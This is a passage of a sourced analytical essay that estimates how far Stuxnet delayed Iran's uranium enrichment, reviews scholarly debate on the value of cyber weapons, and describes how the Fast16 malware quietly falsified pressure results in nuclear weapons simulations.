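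- One and a half to two years. David Sanger's 2012 article in the *New York Times* attributed this range to internal estimates by the Obama administration. It did not explain how officials had reached it.
- Two years. Langner gave this as his own estimate in 2013, without a calculation. He added that destroying every running centrifuge at once would not have cost Iran any longer.
- Slower expansion, but no delay to the stock of enriched uranium. This was the Institute for Science and International Security's conclusion in February 2011, after it had compared successive IAEA reports. Iran Times quotes it as saying that Stuxnet "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup of LEU", meaning low-enriched uranium.
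- A temporary slow-down. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, whom the Cato Institute quotes, wrote that at best Stuxnet produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". He worked from the public record of the attack and gave no number of months.
- No visible setback. Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London reached this conclusion from the IAEA's inventories in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), an article in the *RUSI Journal*. She thought Iran might even have gained.

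Langner's estimate of a two-year delay looks long for the loss of the whole working plant, and longer still for the loss of part of it, when roughly checked against the inspectors' counts. Between February and November 2009 Iran installed about 3,150 centrifuges, or 350 a month. At that rate, replacing all 4,000 or so machines then enriching would have taken less than a year, and less still if Iran had used machines already standing idle. Some of the 5,000 spares that Langner counted were probably in the damaged A26 module, since their number is close to the number of machines the IAEA listed as installed but not receiving gas. Even so, his estimate makes sense only if most of the delay came from confusion among Iran's engineers rather than from broken machines.

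### Barzashka's argument and the replies

Barzashka relies on the IAEA's physical inventories, which she considers the most credible information available about the programme. They show that output rose every year, including the period when Stuxnet was supposedly wrecking the plant. She found little verifiable evidence for the many claims that the worm had crippled Natanz. According to Infosecurity Magazine, she acknowledged that output might have grown even faster without Stuxnet, but said "it is evident that there was no setback during that period".

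The concession matters more than she suggests. Rising output rules out a collapse, but sabotage could still have made production grow more slowly than it otherwise would have. Albright and colleagues made a similar point in 2010, writing that rising output hid any effect on the machines, since operators may have hurried to replace broken centrifuges in the cascades that were still enriching. In his reply, Langner accepted that Stuxnet had not destroyed a substantial number of centrifuges or greatly reduced production, but he did not consider this a failure because he thought the attackers wanted only gradual wear.

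Lindsay agreed that the attackers had held back, but he drew a less flattering conclusion. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, his 2014 exchange of letters with Kello in *International Security*, he wrote that the payload "merely degraded enrichment efficiency" and that the need for secrecy limited what it could attempt. The damage had to pass for ordinary breakdowns, so it could not be much greater than ordinary breakdowns would cause.

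Barzashka also argued that Stuxnet benefited Iran on balance, assuming its government wanted a bomb or the ability to build one. On this argument, the attack led Iran to protect its plants better, which would make later attacks harder. It also convinced the rest of the world that the programme was in serious trouble, so they let it progress quietly. The first effect is plausible, although it happened only because the worm was discovered. Lindsay adds that Iran got free advice and software patches from security researchers around the world. The second effect is harder to believe, because the IAEA kept publishing quarterly figures that showed Iran's stock of enriched uranium growing.

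The Cato Institute goes further and suggests that the attack spurred Iran to produce more. Output did rise from about 80 to 120 kilograms a month, but the rise had begun by the winter of 2009–10, months before VirusBlokAda found the worm. Iran may have known about the attack earlier than it admitted. In November 2010 Salehi claimed that Iranian staff had found the virus exactly where it was trying to get in and had stopped it from doing harm, but Ahmadinejad contradicted him by admitting damage. Iran might also have responded to the breakages without knowing their cause. Neither possibility explains the rise better than engineers gaining experience.

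### Delay compared with what?

The delay Stuxnet caused is the date when Iran reached some goal minus the date when it would have reached it without Stuxnet. The actual date is usually on record, but estimating the date without Stuxnet requires choosing a goal, a course that the programme would otherwise have followed, and the share of the shortfall to blame on the worm. Estimating how long sabotage would delay an AI project requires the same choices.

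Much of the disagreement about the delay comes from the choice of goal. The delay looks long if the goal is a number of working centrifuges. The number receiving gas reached 4,920 in June 2009 and did not pass that level until between November 2010 and February 2011, 17 to 20 months later. This is close to the administration's estimate of one and a half to two years, and officials may have reasoned this way, although nobody has published their method. If Iran's goal was instead to build up a stock of low-enriched uranium, the inspection reports show no interruption longer than a few weeks. The stock had grown to 8,271 kilograms by 2013, according to the Cato Institute, nearly ten times the 2008 figure.

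A third possible goal was a bomb, and the loss is hardest to measure against it because Iran had not publicly chosen to build one. An analyst can at most estimate how long Iran would have taken after deciding to. For a fixed amount of enrichment, the time is inversely proportional to the number of machines. The 3,772 machines in use in January 2010 would have needed 30 per cent longer than the 4,920 in use the previous June. But in an emergency Iran could also have fed gas to its idle machines. With those included, it had 6,724 machines ready in January and 7,052 in June, and the time would have increased by only about five per cent. Some of the idle machines had never run, so the true increase is probably between the two.

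Iran also moved closer to weapons-grade material when its main plant was at its worst. On 9 February 2010, 11 days after the count that showed the damaged cascades, it began enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent at a smaller pilot plant at Natanz. By that November it had made about 33 kilograms of this material. Judged by its highest level of enrichment, the programme sped up during the attack.

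The percentages in press reports need similar care because they can be fractions of different totals. Albright and colleagues describe 1,000 centrifuges as just over ten per cent of those installed, while the Cato Institute describes about 980 as a fifth of the plant. The first figure is a share of all the machines in the hall, and the second is a share of those receiving gas in the middle of 2009.

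### From broken machines to months

Suppose a plant normally runs 5,000 centrifuges that each produce about the same amount, and 1,000 of them stand idle for six months. The plant loses a fifth of its output over that time, or 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months of full production. Once the machines are running again, the plant reaches any given total about five weeks later than it otherwise would have.

The real shortfall lasted longer than six months. The next table applies the same method to the inspectors' counts, under increasingly generous assumptions about what Iran would have done without Stuxnet. Each delay is how much later Iran reached the amount of enriched uranium it actually had by about the start of November 2010 than it would have under that assumption.

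| What Iran would have done without Stuxnet | Delay |
|---|---|
| Kept the 4,920 machines of June 2009 in use | about 3 months |
| Run both of its first two modules (5,904 machines) from November 2009 | about 4 months |
| Run all 54 cascades (8,856 machines) from November 2009 | about 6½ months |
| The same, with each machine also producing as much in 2009 as it did in 2010 | about 9 months |

The entire shortfall is attributed to Stuxnet in every row, so each figure is an upper limit under that row's assumption. The last row has the most extreme assumption, that all of Iran's improvement in 2010 was recovery from sabotage, and the delay to the uranium stock is still less than a year. The delay could be longer only if, without Stuxnet, Iran would have installed centrifuges in its empty modules during 2010.

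The estimate in the first row is the easiest to defend, because Iran had already shown that it could keep 4,920 machines in use. Allowing for ordinary breakages lowers it somewhat. It is therefore reasonable to estimate that Iran's stock of enriched uranium fell short by one to three months of production, while the number of machines stalled for 17 to 20 months. Both figures can be correct, and an official who wanted to show that the operation had worked would naturally quote the longer one.

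### What could stretch the delay to a year or more

Estimates that Stuxnet set Iranian enrichment back by a year or more depend on losses that do not appear in the uranium figures. The main possibilities are that Iran stopped expanding the plant, its engineers lost time looking for faults, and it stopped trusting its equipment.

There is good evidence that expansion stopped. Iran had been installing about 350 centrifuges a month through most of 2009, and a year later it had slightly fewer installed than at the peak. Installation work in other modules continued, but no centrifuges went into them. The new plant at Fordow, near Qom, still had no centrifuges in mid-November 2010, though Iran had said it would open in 2011.

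The reason the expansion stopped is much less certain. Broken machines can explain part of it, but in August 2010 A28 had 18 cascades installed and none was receiving gas. Either Iran was short of something other than centrifuges, or it did not want to use them. Langner thought Iran was in no hurry and preferred a long-term build-up. Iran's engineers also had other work in 2010, including enriching uranium to 20 per cent and testing newer types of centrifuge.

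Sanctions and shortages of parts are another explanation. Albright and colleagues thought that efforts to disrupt Iran's illegal purchases abroad had significantly slowed the centrifuge programme. They also mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had sabotaged Turkish power units at the pilot plant, with limited damage. The Security Council's resolution of June 2010 came too late to explain the fall in 2009, but earlier resolutions were already in force. A shortage of uranium gas cannot explain the fall. Iran's conversion plant made none after August 2009, but it had already produced 371 tonnes, measured as uranium, and the enrichment plant had used less than a tenth of that by late 2010.

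Each centrifuge lost to Stuxnet would have mattered more if Iran was short of materials to build replacements. Iran Times reports that the Institute for Science and International Security, in its February 2011 update, suggested Iran might have enough materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in total. The institute counted 9,000 already installed and another 1,000 lost to routine breakage, which would have left materials for 2,000 to 5,000 more. Replacing the 1,000 lost to Stuxnet would have used up a fifth to a half of that reserve. This is the best argument that Stuxnet delayed Iran much longer than the lost output suggests, but it depends on an estimated limit that either did not exist or that Iran got around. The Cato Institute notes that the number of operating centrifuges kept growing until the interim nuclear agreement of November 2013.

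There is little evidence that Stuxnet diverted Iranian engineers from other work. The clearest sign is a halt in November 2010, which lasted less than 17 days. Iran was feeding 29 cascades on 5 November and none on the 16th, and on the 22nd it told the IAEA that 28 were running again. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, called the halt mysterious and asked whether Stuxnet was responsible. Iran gave no reason, but it may have been repairing damage or clearing the worm from its computers. *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, says that Iranian scientists repeatedly interrupted enrichment while they looked for the cause of the trouble. It names no source, and the steady output of 2010 makes long interruptions unlikely. It also concedes that nobody will know whether the delay mattered until governments release the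 documents.

If operators had lost trust in the equipment, that would explain some of the plant's odd behaviour. Seven of the A26 cascades were spinning under vacuum in May 2010 and six in August, yet the number of A26 cascades receiving gas stayed at six from November 2009 to August 2010. Operators who suspected a fault might well have run machines empty before risking gas in them. But Iran had been cautious long before the speed attack. In mid-2008, a government official who followed the programme told the institute that Iran already ran the IR-1 below its intended speed to reduce breakages. No Iranian engineer has publicly described losing confidence in the control systems. Langner's account of frustrated staff is based on how he thinks such failures would affect any control engineer.

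## Did Stuxnet show cyber weapons to be decisive or limited?

If Iran lost only one to three months' production of enriched uranium to Stuxnet, the attack was not decisive at Natanz. Scholars of international security have mostly argued about what it implies for other attacks. Some think it proved that code can do work that used to need bombers, so more states, and perhaps private groups, will attack this way. Others think it proved how little code can do, since two of the world's most capable governments spent years on one plant and barely slowed it. Both sides had little other evidence. In his 2014 exchange of letters with Kello, Lindsay said he knew of no other cyberattack that had damaged physical infrastructure.

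### The case for a large change

After three years of analysis, Langner concluded that cyber weapons work and will matter greatly to military strategy in this century. His reasoning starts from Stuxnet's methods for attacking controllers, which he thinks attackers could reuse at many other kinds of plant. If he is right, the next attacker may not need a state's resources.

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, doubted that anyone could reuse the worm (*In Defense of Stuxnet*, 2012). He is not the Lewis who collected the record on Libya's centrifuges. He argued that attackers can usually use such code only once, because manufacturers fix the programming errors after an attack exposes them. He also noted that the worm infected systems around the world but damaged only one.

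Lewis is right about the Windows flaws, but his argument is weaker for the controllers, because Stuxnet used their intended features, which Siemens could not quickly patch. The lack of damage outside Natanz is also poor evidence against Langner, because the worm checked for Natanz and a new attacker would write different checks. Slayton's point that attackers must study each new plant afresh is a stronger objection to Langner.

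Later attacks partly support him. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), a University of Amsterdam thesis, describes how attackers disabled control systems in Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016, cutting power to large parts of the country for several hours. These attacks show that industrial systems outside Iran were also exposed, but most accounts blame Russia for them, so they do not show that a group without a state behind it could do the same.

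*The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution* (Kello, 2013) argues that cyber weapons widen the range of harm that states can suffer between war and peace, make defence harder and make relations between states less stable. Kello thought it dangerous that scholars had mostly ignored these weapons, because governments come under pressure to use or respond to a new weapon before they have worked out what it is for.

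### Lindsay's reply

In a 2013 article in *Security Studies*, Lindsay had already used Stuxnet to test what he called the Cyber Revolution thesis. The table gives the three claims he tested, his conclusions, and the main difficulty with each conclusion.

| Cyber Revolution thesis | Lindsay's conclusion from Stuxnet | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The internet gives weaker states an advantage over stronger ones | Cyber weapons slightly increase the power of the strong over the weak | By 2012 Iran had built malware that destroyed data on more than 35,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, according to Aanonsen |
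| Attack is getting easier and defence harder | Building such a weapon is complex, and defence is more feasible than people think | Iran failed to stop the worm before it reached the controllers |
| Anonymous attackers undermine deterrence | States find cyberattack most attractive when deterrence still works | One case cannot show what states do when deterrence fails |

Lindsay's point about deterrence is the least obvious. The reasoning is probably that a government that fears the consequences of open war will look for something secret and limited instead. Aanonsen's account of the decision, which draws on Sanger and Zetter, fits this reasoning. President Bush could support an Israeli air strike or continue negotiations that might fail, and he asked for a third option.

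In his letter to *International Security*, Lindsay accused Kello of assuming that technology determines strategy. Kello had written that the torpedo boat made Britain's battle fleet obsolete by 1914. Lindsay replied that the torpedo boat itself became obsolete, because the British fitted their ships with searchlights, small guns and thicker armour. He expected defenders to adapt to cyberattack in the same way. Iran had not taken even simple precautions, leaving default passwords in place and publicly known flaws unpatched. Lindsay also asked where all the major attacks were if cyberspace favoured attackers so heavily.

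Kello replied that he had never claimed technology alone decides anything, and that who has a weapon matters more than the weapon itself. He answered Lindsay's question by asking, "Where are all the nuclear attacks?" and suggested that fear of retaliation might be holding states back. His comparison is logically sound, because weak weapons and restraint would both result in few attacks. But the destructive power of nuclear weapons is not in doubt, whereas the most physically destructive case on Kello's list was Stuxnet, and Iran replaced the centrifuges.

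They also disagreed about where the weakness at Natanz lay. Lindsay said it was in Windows and the Siemens software, not in the controllers. Kello replied that the controllers were flawed by design, because they depended on the computers used to program them and could not detect tampering that came through them. He is right that this was a deeper weakness than a programming error. But Langner had told him in an interview that Iran could have dealt with it by tracking changes to the controller programs with a tool independent of those computers. Such a modest fix supports Lindsay's view that defence was feasible.

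Kello's best arguments concern dangers that Stuxnet does not illustrate. He worried that one state might mistake spying for preparation for an attack, and that private hackers might start a crisis governments could not control. His example was Estonia in 2007, when officials considered invoking NATO's collective defence clause as attacks disabled essential services. Stuxnet was a state operation, and Iran did not respond with open force. Lindsay's reading of Stuxnet is therefore stronger, even if Kello is right about the risk of accidental crises.

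### Damage that does not last

Lindsay's colleague Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that most cyber damage is temporary, because victims can usually repair networks and restart power grids fairly quickly. Temporary damage helps an attacker who follows it with soldiers or bombs, or who permanently weakens the enemy in some other way. Otherwise it mostly alerts and angers the victim.

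He illustrated this by imagining that Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor with bombs that disabled ships for only hours, days or weeks. Japan would have provoked the United States without weakening it for long enough for Japan to prepare its own defences. The attack would have made sense only as the opening of an invasion, which Japan could not carry out.

Stuxnet differs from the cyberattacks Gartzke treats as typical because it broke centrifuges, which can't be repaired by reloading software. But Iran could replace them. Its uranium stock kept growing and no military attack followed until 2025, so the operation looks much like the isolated strike that Gartzke expected to achieve little.

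The best reply to him is that a delay can be valuable in itself. The attackers wanted time for diplomacy and were not trying to conquer Iran. Aanonsen reports a claim that the attack helped bring Iran to the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear agreement, by showing how far the United States and Israel would go. The evidence for this is thin. The agreement came five years after Stuxnet was discovered and followed years of sanctions, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium had grown greatly in the meantime.

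Gartzke also thought cyber weapons were poor tools for making threats. In the 1990s, the United States could reveal that it had stealth aircraft without losing much, because other countries were slow to find countermeasures. But a government that proves it can enter a rival's network helps the rival close the hole. He called such weapons "use and lose" capabilities. MAIM faces the same problem because it relies on threats of sabotage.

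Gartzke expected cyberattacks to appeal mainly to strong states facing weaker opponents, which matches Lindsay's conclusion. Their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently, since Lindsay had read Gartzke's drafts and the two were collaborating on a related project.

Thomas Rid, as Gartzke summarises him, argued that cyberwar is not war because it causes too little violence and too few casualties. By that standard Stuxnet was sabotage. Rid's argument is a useful correction to talk of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", but it does not settle how valuable such sabotage is. Gartzke made the same objection when he wrote that cyberwar "does not need to be war to make war obsolete". If states could get what they wanted by sabotage, strategists would have little reason to care whether it counted as war, but Gartzke thought states could not.

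### Lewis's defence of the operation

Lewis thought Stuxnet was a good policy choice but not the start of a new era. Cyberattack was already an established military tool, and he compared it to a missile with long range, some secrecy and a small warhead. The alternatives in Iran were air strikes, missiles, sabotage teams or even occupation, and all carried a greater risk of casualties and escalation. Stuxnet produced no film of burning buildings and no captured pilots. Lewis regretted only that it was discovered too early.

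He also wrote that the code cost much less than one F-16 fighter, though the code was only part of the expense. His claim that there was no collateral damage is true only if damage means broken machinery and casualties, because the owners of roughly 100,000 infected computers had to remove the worm.

It is harder to tell whether Stuxnet prevented an air strike or merely came before one. Scholars of escalation call the first possibility substitution. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argued in 2020 that a cyber operation can release pressure by letting a government act without conventional force. Aanonsen describes a clearer example of substitution from 2019, when US Cyber Command attacked Iranian intelligence and missile control systems on the same day that President Trump rejected a conventional strike.

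Whether Stuxnet averted an air strike depends on how close Israel was to bombing Natanz in 2008 or 2009. Israel was pressing for a strike, according to Aanonsen, but that does not show it had decided to carry one out, and it may also have been using the threat to influence Washington. The American bombing of Natanz in 2025 shows that the worm did not remove the reasons for an attack. Lewis could fairly answer that 15 years without one was a good result. But sanctions, negotiations and changes of government may also have helped delay an attack, and nobody can say how much of the delay was due to Stuxnet.

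Lewis predicted that states would be no more likely to damage the United States or its allies physically after Stuxnet than before, though he allowed that Iran might be less cautious than others. Iran did launch cyberattacks, but mostly to destroy data and interrupt services. Besides attacking Saudi Aramco, it disrupted American banks in 2012 and 2013. Analysts disagree about whether the bank attacks were revenge for Stuxnet or a response to sanctions, so it is hard to tell how much retaliation the operation provoked.

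### Maschmeyer's trade-off

Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), offered a general explanation of why cyber operations disappoint. He compares them to older forms of subversion, in which spies infiltrate an institution and turn it against its owner. Both depend on secretly exploiting a system that belongs to somebody else, which takes careful work. He argues that this limits three things:

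- speed, the time from starting an operation until it has an effect;
- intensity, which combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are;
- control, meaning control over the infiltrated system and over the effects of using it.

According to Maschmeyer, an attacker who gains in speed, intensity or control tends to lose on the other two. He tested the idea on Russia's cyber operations against Ukraine, including five major disruptive ones. He reasoned that if the trade-off constrained Russia, a leading cyber power facing a much weaker opponent in a conflict that had lasted for years, it should constrain most attackers elsewhere.

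Stuxnet allows another test, because its attackers changed their methods partway through.

| | Version 0.5 | Versions of 2009 and 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | At least two years from the first server registration to the earliest known copy; date of any damage unknown | Five to seven months from the first release to the worst losses at Natanz |
| Intensity | Up to 984 centrifuges for each infected controller; no confirmed damage | Probably several hundred centrifuges beyond normal breakage |
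| Control | Spread only in Siemens project files | Spread to about 100,000 computers |
| Secrecy | Nobody recognised it for about five years | Discovered within a year of the first release |

Stuxnet broadly fits Maschmeyer's theory. The attackers moved to a version that spread more easily and probably broke more machines, but they lost control of where it went. However, Maschmeyer expects a gain in speed, intensity or control to weaken the other two, and if both speed and intensity improved, the attackers lost only control. A reviewer of his later book, writing for the legal and security website Lawfare, said more loosely that an attacker can often achieve two of the three aims, which fits Stuxnet better.

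The comparison is also less clear-cut than the table suggests. No one knows what version 0.5 broke, so the gain in intensity is only probable. Some of the extra speed must have come from experience and from intelligence the attackers already had. The worst damage took about four years if measured from the server registration in 2005, as Maschmeyer's definition would suggest.

Control is a problem too, because the attackers lost control of the worm's spread but not of the damage, which nobody has reported at any other plant. Their clearest loss was secrecy. Maschmeyer added secrecy as a fourth factor in 2022, which makes the theory fit Stuxnet better but also harder to refute, since a loss on any of the four factors can now explain a gain on another. If Langner is right that the attackers had stopped caring about discovery, they gave up secrecy willingly.

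The 2019 attack on Iran's missile systems fits the theory more simply. American planners needed only weeks to prepare it, but the known result was a breach of computer systems, with no report of lasting physical damage.

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that the theory leaves out several important factors. As Aanonsen summarises him, one operation can hit many systems at once, repeated operations can add up, and states may have achieved little because they have not yet tried for more. He thought Russia's invasion of Ukraine might lead governments to take greater risks. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, answered that cyber operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent, because attackers then have more to hide and less time to prepare.

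The Natanz attack partly supports each view. The speed attack relied on repetition, as Healey would expect. Yet the attackers could wait because Iran was not rushing to build a bomb. The United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2025, when it wanted them destroyed.

*A new and better quiet option?* (Maschmeyer, 2023) distinguishes three strategies of subversion (manipulation, erosion and overthrow) and concludes that cyber operations can carry out only erosion. Stuxnet, which gradually wore down the rotors, is a good example.

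### Stuxnet's effect on the debate

Aanonsen asks why experts came to regard cyber operations as strategically important, and does not try to decide who is right. Aanonsen argues that Stuxnet changed what politicians, companies and scholars imagined such operations could do, and that they then spent money and wrote policy accordingly. The thesis chapter on Stuxnet also appeared as an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in 2025.

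The evidence is largely what people wrote and said. After Stuxnet's discovery, American officials warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", and Leon Panetta, then secretary of defence, compared the danger to the 11 September 2001 attacks. Research on cyber war and deterrence flourished, then fell out of fashion after 2016, when Russian interference in the US presidential election turned attention to propaganda and leaks. Interest therefore followed the latest shocking event more closely than it followed measured damage.

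This argument about the experts is persuasive, but it cannot show whether Stuxnet was useful, because the fear may have been exaggerated even if the weapon was effective. Aanonsen's table also illustrates how a number becomes accepted. It lists 1,000 centrifuges as destroyed without mentioning that the figure is inferred from disconnected cascades.

Lindsay's view has shifted in a similar direction. According to *Stuxnet revisited*, the Hertie School's announcement of a talk he gave in Berlin about a decade after the worm was discovered, he thinks Stuxnet has affected scholars' understanding of cyber warfare more than it affected Iranian enrichment. He now sees it as one part of a set of secret campaigns that lasted two decades, and thinks most studies were wrong to treat it as a single act of cyber warfare. Chris Morton, in an earlier history of cyber conflict, had called it the centrepiece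 of a broader campaign, and Lewis had described it as a chapter in more than 30 years of covert struggle between the United States and Iran.

The record supports seeing Stuxnet as part of a wider campaign. Flame, Duqu, doctored equipment, the reported Dutch agent and the sanctions all belong to the same effort against Iran's programme. So an operation that achieved little alone may have been worthwhile if it yielded intelligence or made Iran distrust its suppliers. But the success of a whole campaign is even harder to measure than that of one attack, and a defender of Stuxnet could credit it with almost anything that went wrong in Iran.

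### What would have to hold for other targets

To extend his view beyond Natanz, Langner would need cases in which attackers without state backing caused serious physical damage to a plant they had not spent years studying. Blackouts lasting a few hours would not be enough. The strongest evidence would be one method working at several plants with little extra preparation.

To support his argument, Kello would need an incident in which private hackers or a misread intrusion pushed governments towards a conflict neither wanted. Lewis would have to show that leaders had been ready to use force and dropped the plan because sabotage gave them an alternative. Government records could show this in the case of Iran, but so far the public has only the recollections of officials who had reasons to defend the operation.

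Lindsay's conclusion depends on how complex the attack is, so it would carry over to any target that an attacker must study in secret and cannot easily copy. It would be weaker where the attacker can buy or rent the same equipment, or where automated tools do much of the skilled labour. Maschmeyer would need to show that the trade-off still holds for such attackers, using operations whose start dates and damage are better known than Stuxnet's.

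Gartzke's argument depends on the victim's ability to recover. Iran did recover, and no competitor was about to overtake it. A victim in a close race might never make up the lost months, so Gartzke would have to show that a delay of that length would not change who finished first.

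## Fast16: malware that falsified nuclear weapons simulations

Scholars debated Stuxnet without knowing about Fast16, another sabotage program built in the same years. Its known files date from the summer of 2005, and it falsified the results of engineering software rather than damaging machinery. The security company SentinelOne published the first public explanation of it, *fast16* (2026), in April but could not say for certain which software it attacked. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) identified the target as simulations of the explosion that compresses uranium in a nuclear weapon.

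### How it came to light

The name fast16 first became public in 2017, when an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed Windows drivers (low-level programs) that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into. It marked some as friendly and instructed operators to withdraw if they found certain others, to avoid running into another country's hackers. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

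According to *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (Zetter, 2026), someone uploaded a copy of the malware to VirusTotal, a public scanning service, that October. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found it in 2019 but could not work out what it did. Years later he and another researcher, Vitaly Kamluk, deciphered it with the help of AI. When they published their findings, only one of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged the main file as malicious, and with limited confidence.

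Fast16's developers compiled its three main parts between 6 June and 30 August 2005. SentinelOne describes fast16 as at least five years older than Stuxnet, which is true only if you count from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. The attackers registered the servers for Stuxnet's version 0.5 in November 2005, about nine weeks after the last fast16 compilation date. Zetter therefore treats the two as contemporaries.

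### What it changed

LS-DYNA and AUTODYN are commercial programs for simulating car crashes, explosions and other violent events. Most of their users don't work on weapons, so fast16 needed a way to identify the few who did.

Fast16 installed a driver that inspected programs as Windows read them from disk. The driver had 101 rules for recognising short sequences of machine instructions. When a program matched a rule, the driver altered the copy in memory. Symantec sorted the rules into nine or ten groups, each for a different compiled release of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. Some rules may target other programs that nobody has identified.

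SentinelOne had searched a collection of old software for the same patterns and found fewer than ten files that matched two or more. The files came from a Chinese suite for designing buildings, a Portuguese program for modelling water, and LS-DYNA. Some of the Chinese files date from as late as 2014, so the attackers cannot have written rules for them, although earlier releases may have contained the same code. Symantec had firmer evidence, because it worked out which settings the inserted code checked and matched them to the two simulation programs.

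Even in a program it targeted, fast16 usually did nothing. Its two more selective routines checked whether the user had chosen one of a few mathematical models, most of them models of high explosives. They then waited for a quantity in the simulation to reach five times its starting value and for the simulated material to pass a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium metal normally has a density of about 19 and, according to Symantec, reaches 30 only under the shock of an implosion.

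From that point the code reduced the pressure figures gradually. In LS-DYNA, the percentage of the true value that the program reported fell in a straight line from 100 per cent at a density of 30 to 1 per cent at 60, or 3.3 percentage points per unit of density. At a density of 33 the program would therefore have reported 100 − (3 × 3.3) = 90.1 per cent of the true value. The simulation did not have to get anywhere near 60 for its results to be falsified.

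The slopes for AUTODYN varied with the software version. The last two columns of the table show the same calculation for the end points that Symantec published.

| Program | Density where the line ends | Share of true value there | Share at density 31 | Share at density 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LS-DYNA | 60 | 1% | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| AUTODYN | 60 | 42% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| AUTODYN | 48 | 8% | 94.9% | 84.7% |
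| AUTODYN | 47 | 10% | 94.7% | 84.1% |
| AUTODYN | 40 | 10% | 91.0% | 73.0% |

A third routine was much cruder. With two exceptions, when an input value was between 30 and 65, the routine immediately cut the output to a tenth and kept it there.

Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis published within days of SentinelOne's report, supports the outline. It found code that left small values unchanged, reduced larger ones linearly, and then held the result constant. It listed 60 and 48 among the settings without identifying what they measured. It also found a reference value of 19.0, close to the ordinary density of uranium, but that alone would not have identified the material, since tungsten and gold are about as dense.

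### What the engineers would have seen

The published accounts differ on how the falsified results would have looked. Zetter writes that the engineers would have seen too little pressure and concluded that their design had failed. But when Symantec tested the tampering on a simulated compression to a density of 33, the material came out more compressed than it should have been. Both could be true of one run, because a material that appears to resist compression less is easier to squeeze, so users might have seen too low a pressure and too high a density. Symantec leaves open whether users saw false failures, false successes or results that just looked odd.

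A false failure would have led engineers to redesign something that already worked, whereas a false success would have led them to stop too early and learn of the mistake only if they tested the real thing. In April, SentinelOne had warned that such errors might contribute to catastrophic damage. David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zetter he highly doubted that faulty calculations had ended up in real systems. He expected the engineers to notice bad results and waste time trying to fix them.

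The error would have been hard to catch by running the simulation on another computer, because Fast16 copied itself across the local network using weak or default administrator passwords. The second computer would have given the same wrong answer. Fast16 did not spread outside that network, so a clean computer kept off it would have exposed the error. It also did not install itself on computers where it found any of 18 security products.

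It is uncertain whether anyone noticed. Albright thought a graph would probably not have looked unusual if the malware lowered the correct values by 1 to 5 per cent. But under the LS-DYNA rule, the reduction stays within 5 per cent only up to a density of about 31.5, and it reaches 10 per cent at 33. Symantec noted that changing one output but not related ones produces inconsistencies that an expert might spot.

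The order of the rules is the best evidence that users noticed something. At least one group of rules for an older release of the software comes after a group for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers saw strange results, blamed the new release and went back to the old one, and that the attackers then added rules for the old release. Symantec also takes the number of versions, up to ten, as a sign that the users changed software fairly often.

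This evidence is suggestive but weak. It assumes that the developers added the groups in the order they appear, which researchers cannot check against an earlier version because they have only one version of fast16. Engineers also return to old releases for ordinary reasons, such as repeating an earlier calculation, and different members of a team may use different releases. The attackers could also have learned of a computer they had missed. Ten builds of two commercial programs over several years is not a remarkable number either.

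If the developers did add the groups one by one, however, the operation must have started well before July 2005, when the known driver, which already contains them all, was compiled. The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) takes the groups as a sign of methodical, sustained work. If the work was that gradual, the operation could be older than Stuxnet, even though the surviving files are only months older than Stuxnet's servers.

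### No evidence of the effect

No public evidence shows what fast16 achieved. Albright told Zetter that "it could have been very disruptive", and Symantec thinks it would probably have delayed the building of a weapon. Both are judgements about what the code could do. Reversemode thought it had probably worked, but formed that view before anyone had confirmed the target.

Outsiders could use inspectors' counts to estimate Stuxnet's effect, but nobody outside the programme that fast16 targeted counted its simulations, and no engineer has described puzzling results. Zetter says it is unclear whether the victims ever found the code.

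Even if Iran was the target, nobody could calculate the delay without knowing how the programme would have gone otherwise. According to Zetter's article, documents that Israel obtained in 2018 show that Iran's weapons work had run into design problems and gaps in scientific knowledge before it halted in 2003. Albright thinks these problems probably persisted. If so, the engineers would have had to explain real failures as well as false ones, as at Natanz.

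### Who built it, and against whom

The NSA's list is the main evidence that the United States or an ally built fast16. It shows that the agency knew the driver's name and had told its operators not to worry about it, which fits an American or allied tool but does not show who wrote the code. Zetter names the United States, Israel or another ally as the likely developer. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* says the United States "may have" developed it. SentinelOne found traces of an old Unix system for tracking changes to source code, which it associates with government and military work. Those traces point to experienced developers but not to a country.

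That Iran was the target is also an inference. Albright based it on the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium. He said academic publications also show that Iranians used both programs in those years. But he could not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. Zetter is less cautious, stating that nuclear experts are certain it was Iran. The institute's analysis, reprinted in part in Homeland Security Newswire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, calls Iran "a credible target".

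Others have put it more strongly. In *Fast16 Malware*, published on 30 April before Symantec had confirmed what the malware attacked, Schneier (2026) called it "probably US in origin" and stated as fact that it had been used against Iran. NPR's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?* was more cautious, describing it as "likely tied" to the hidden part of the conflict over Iran's programme.

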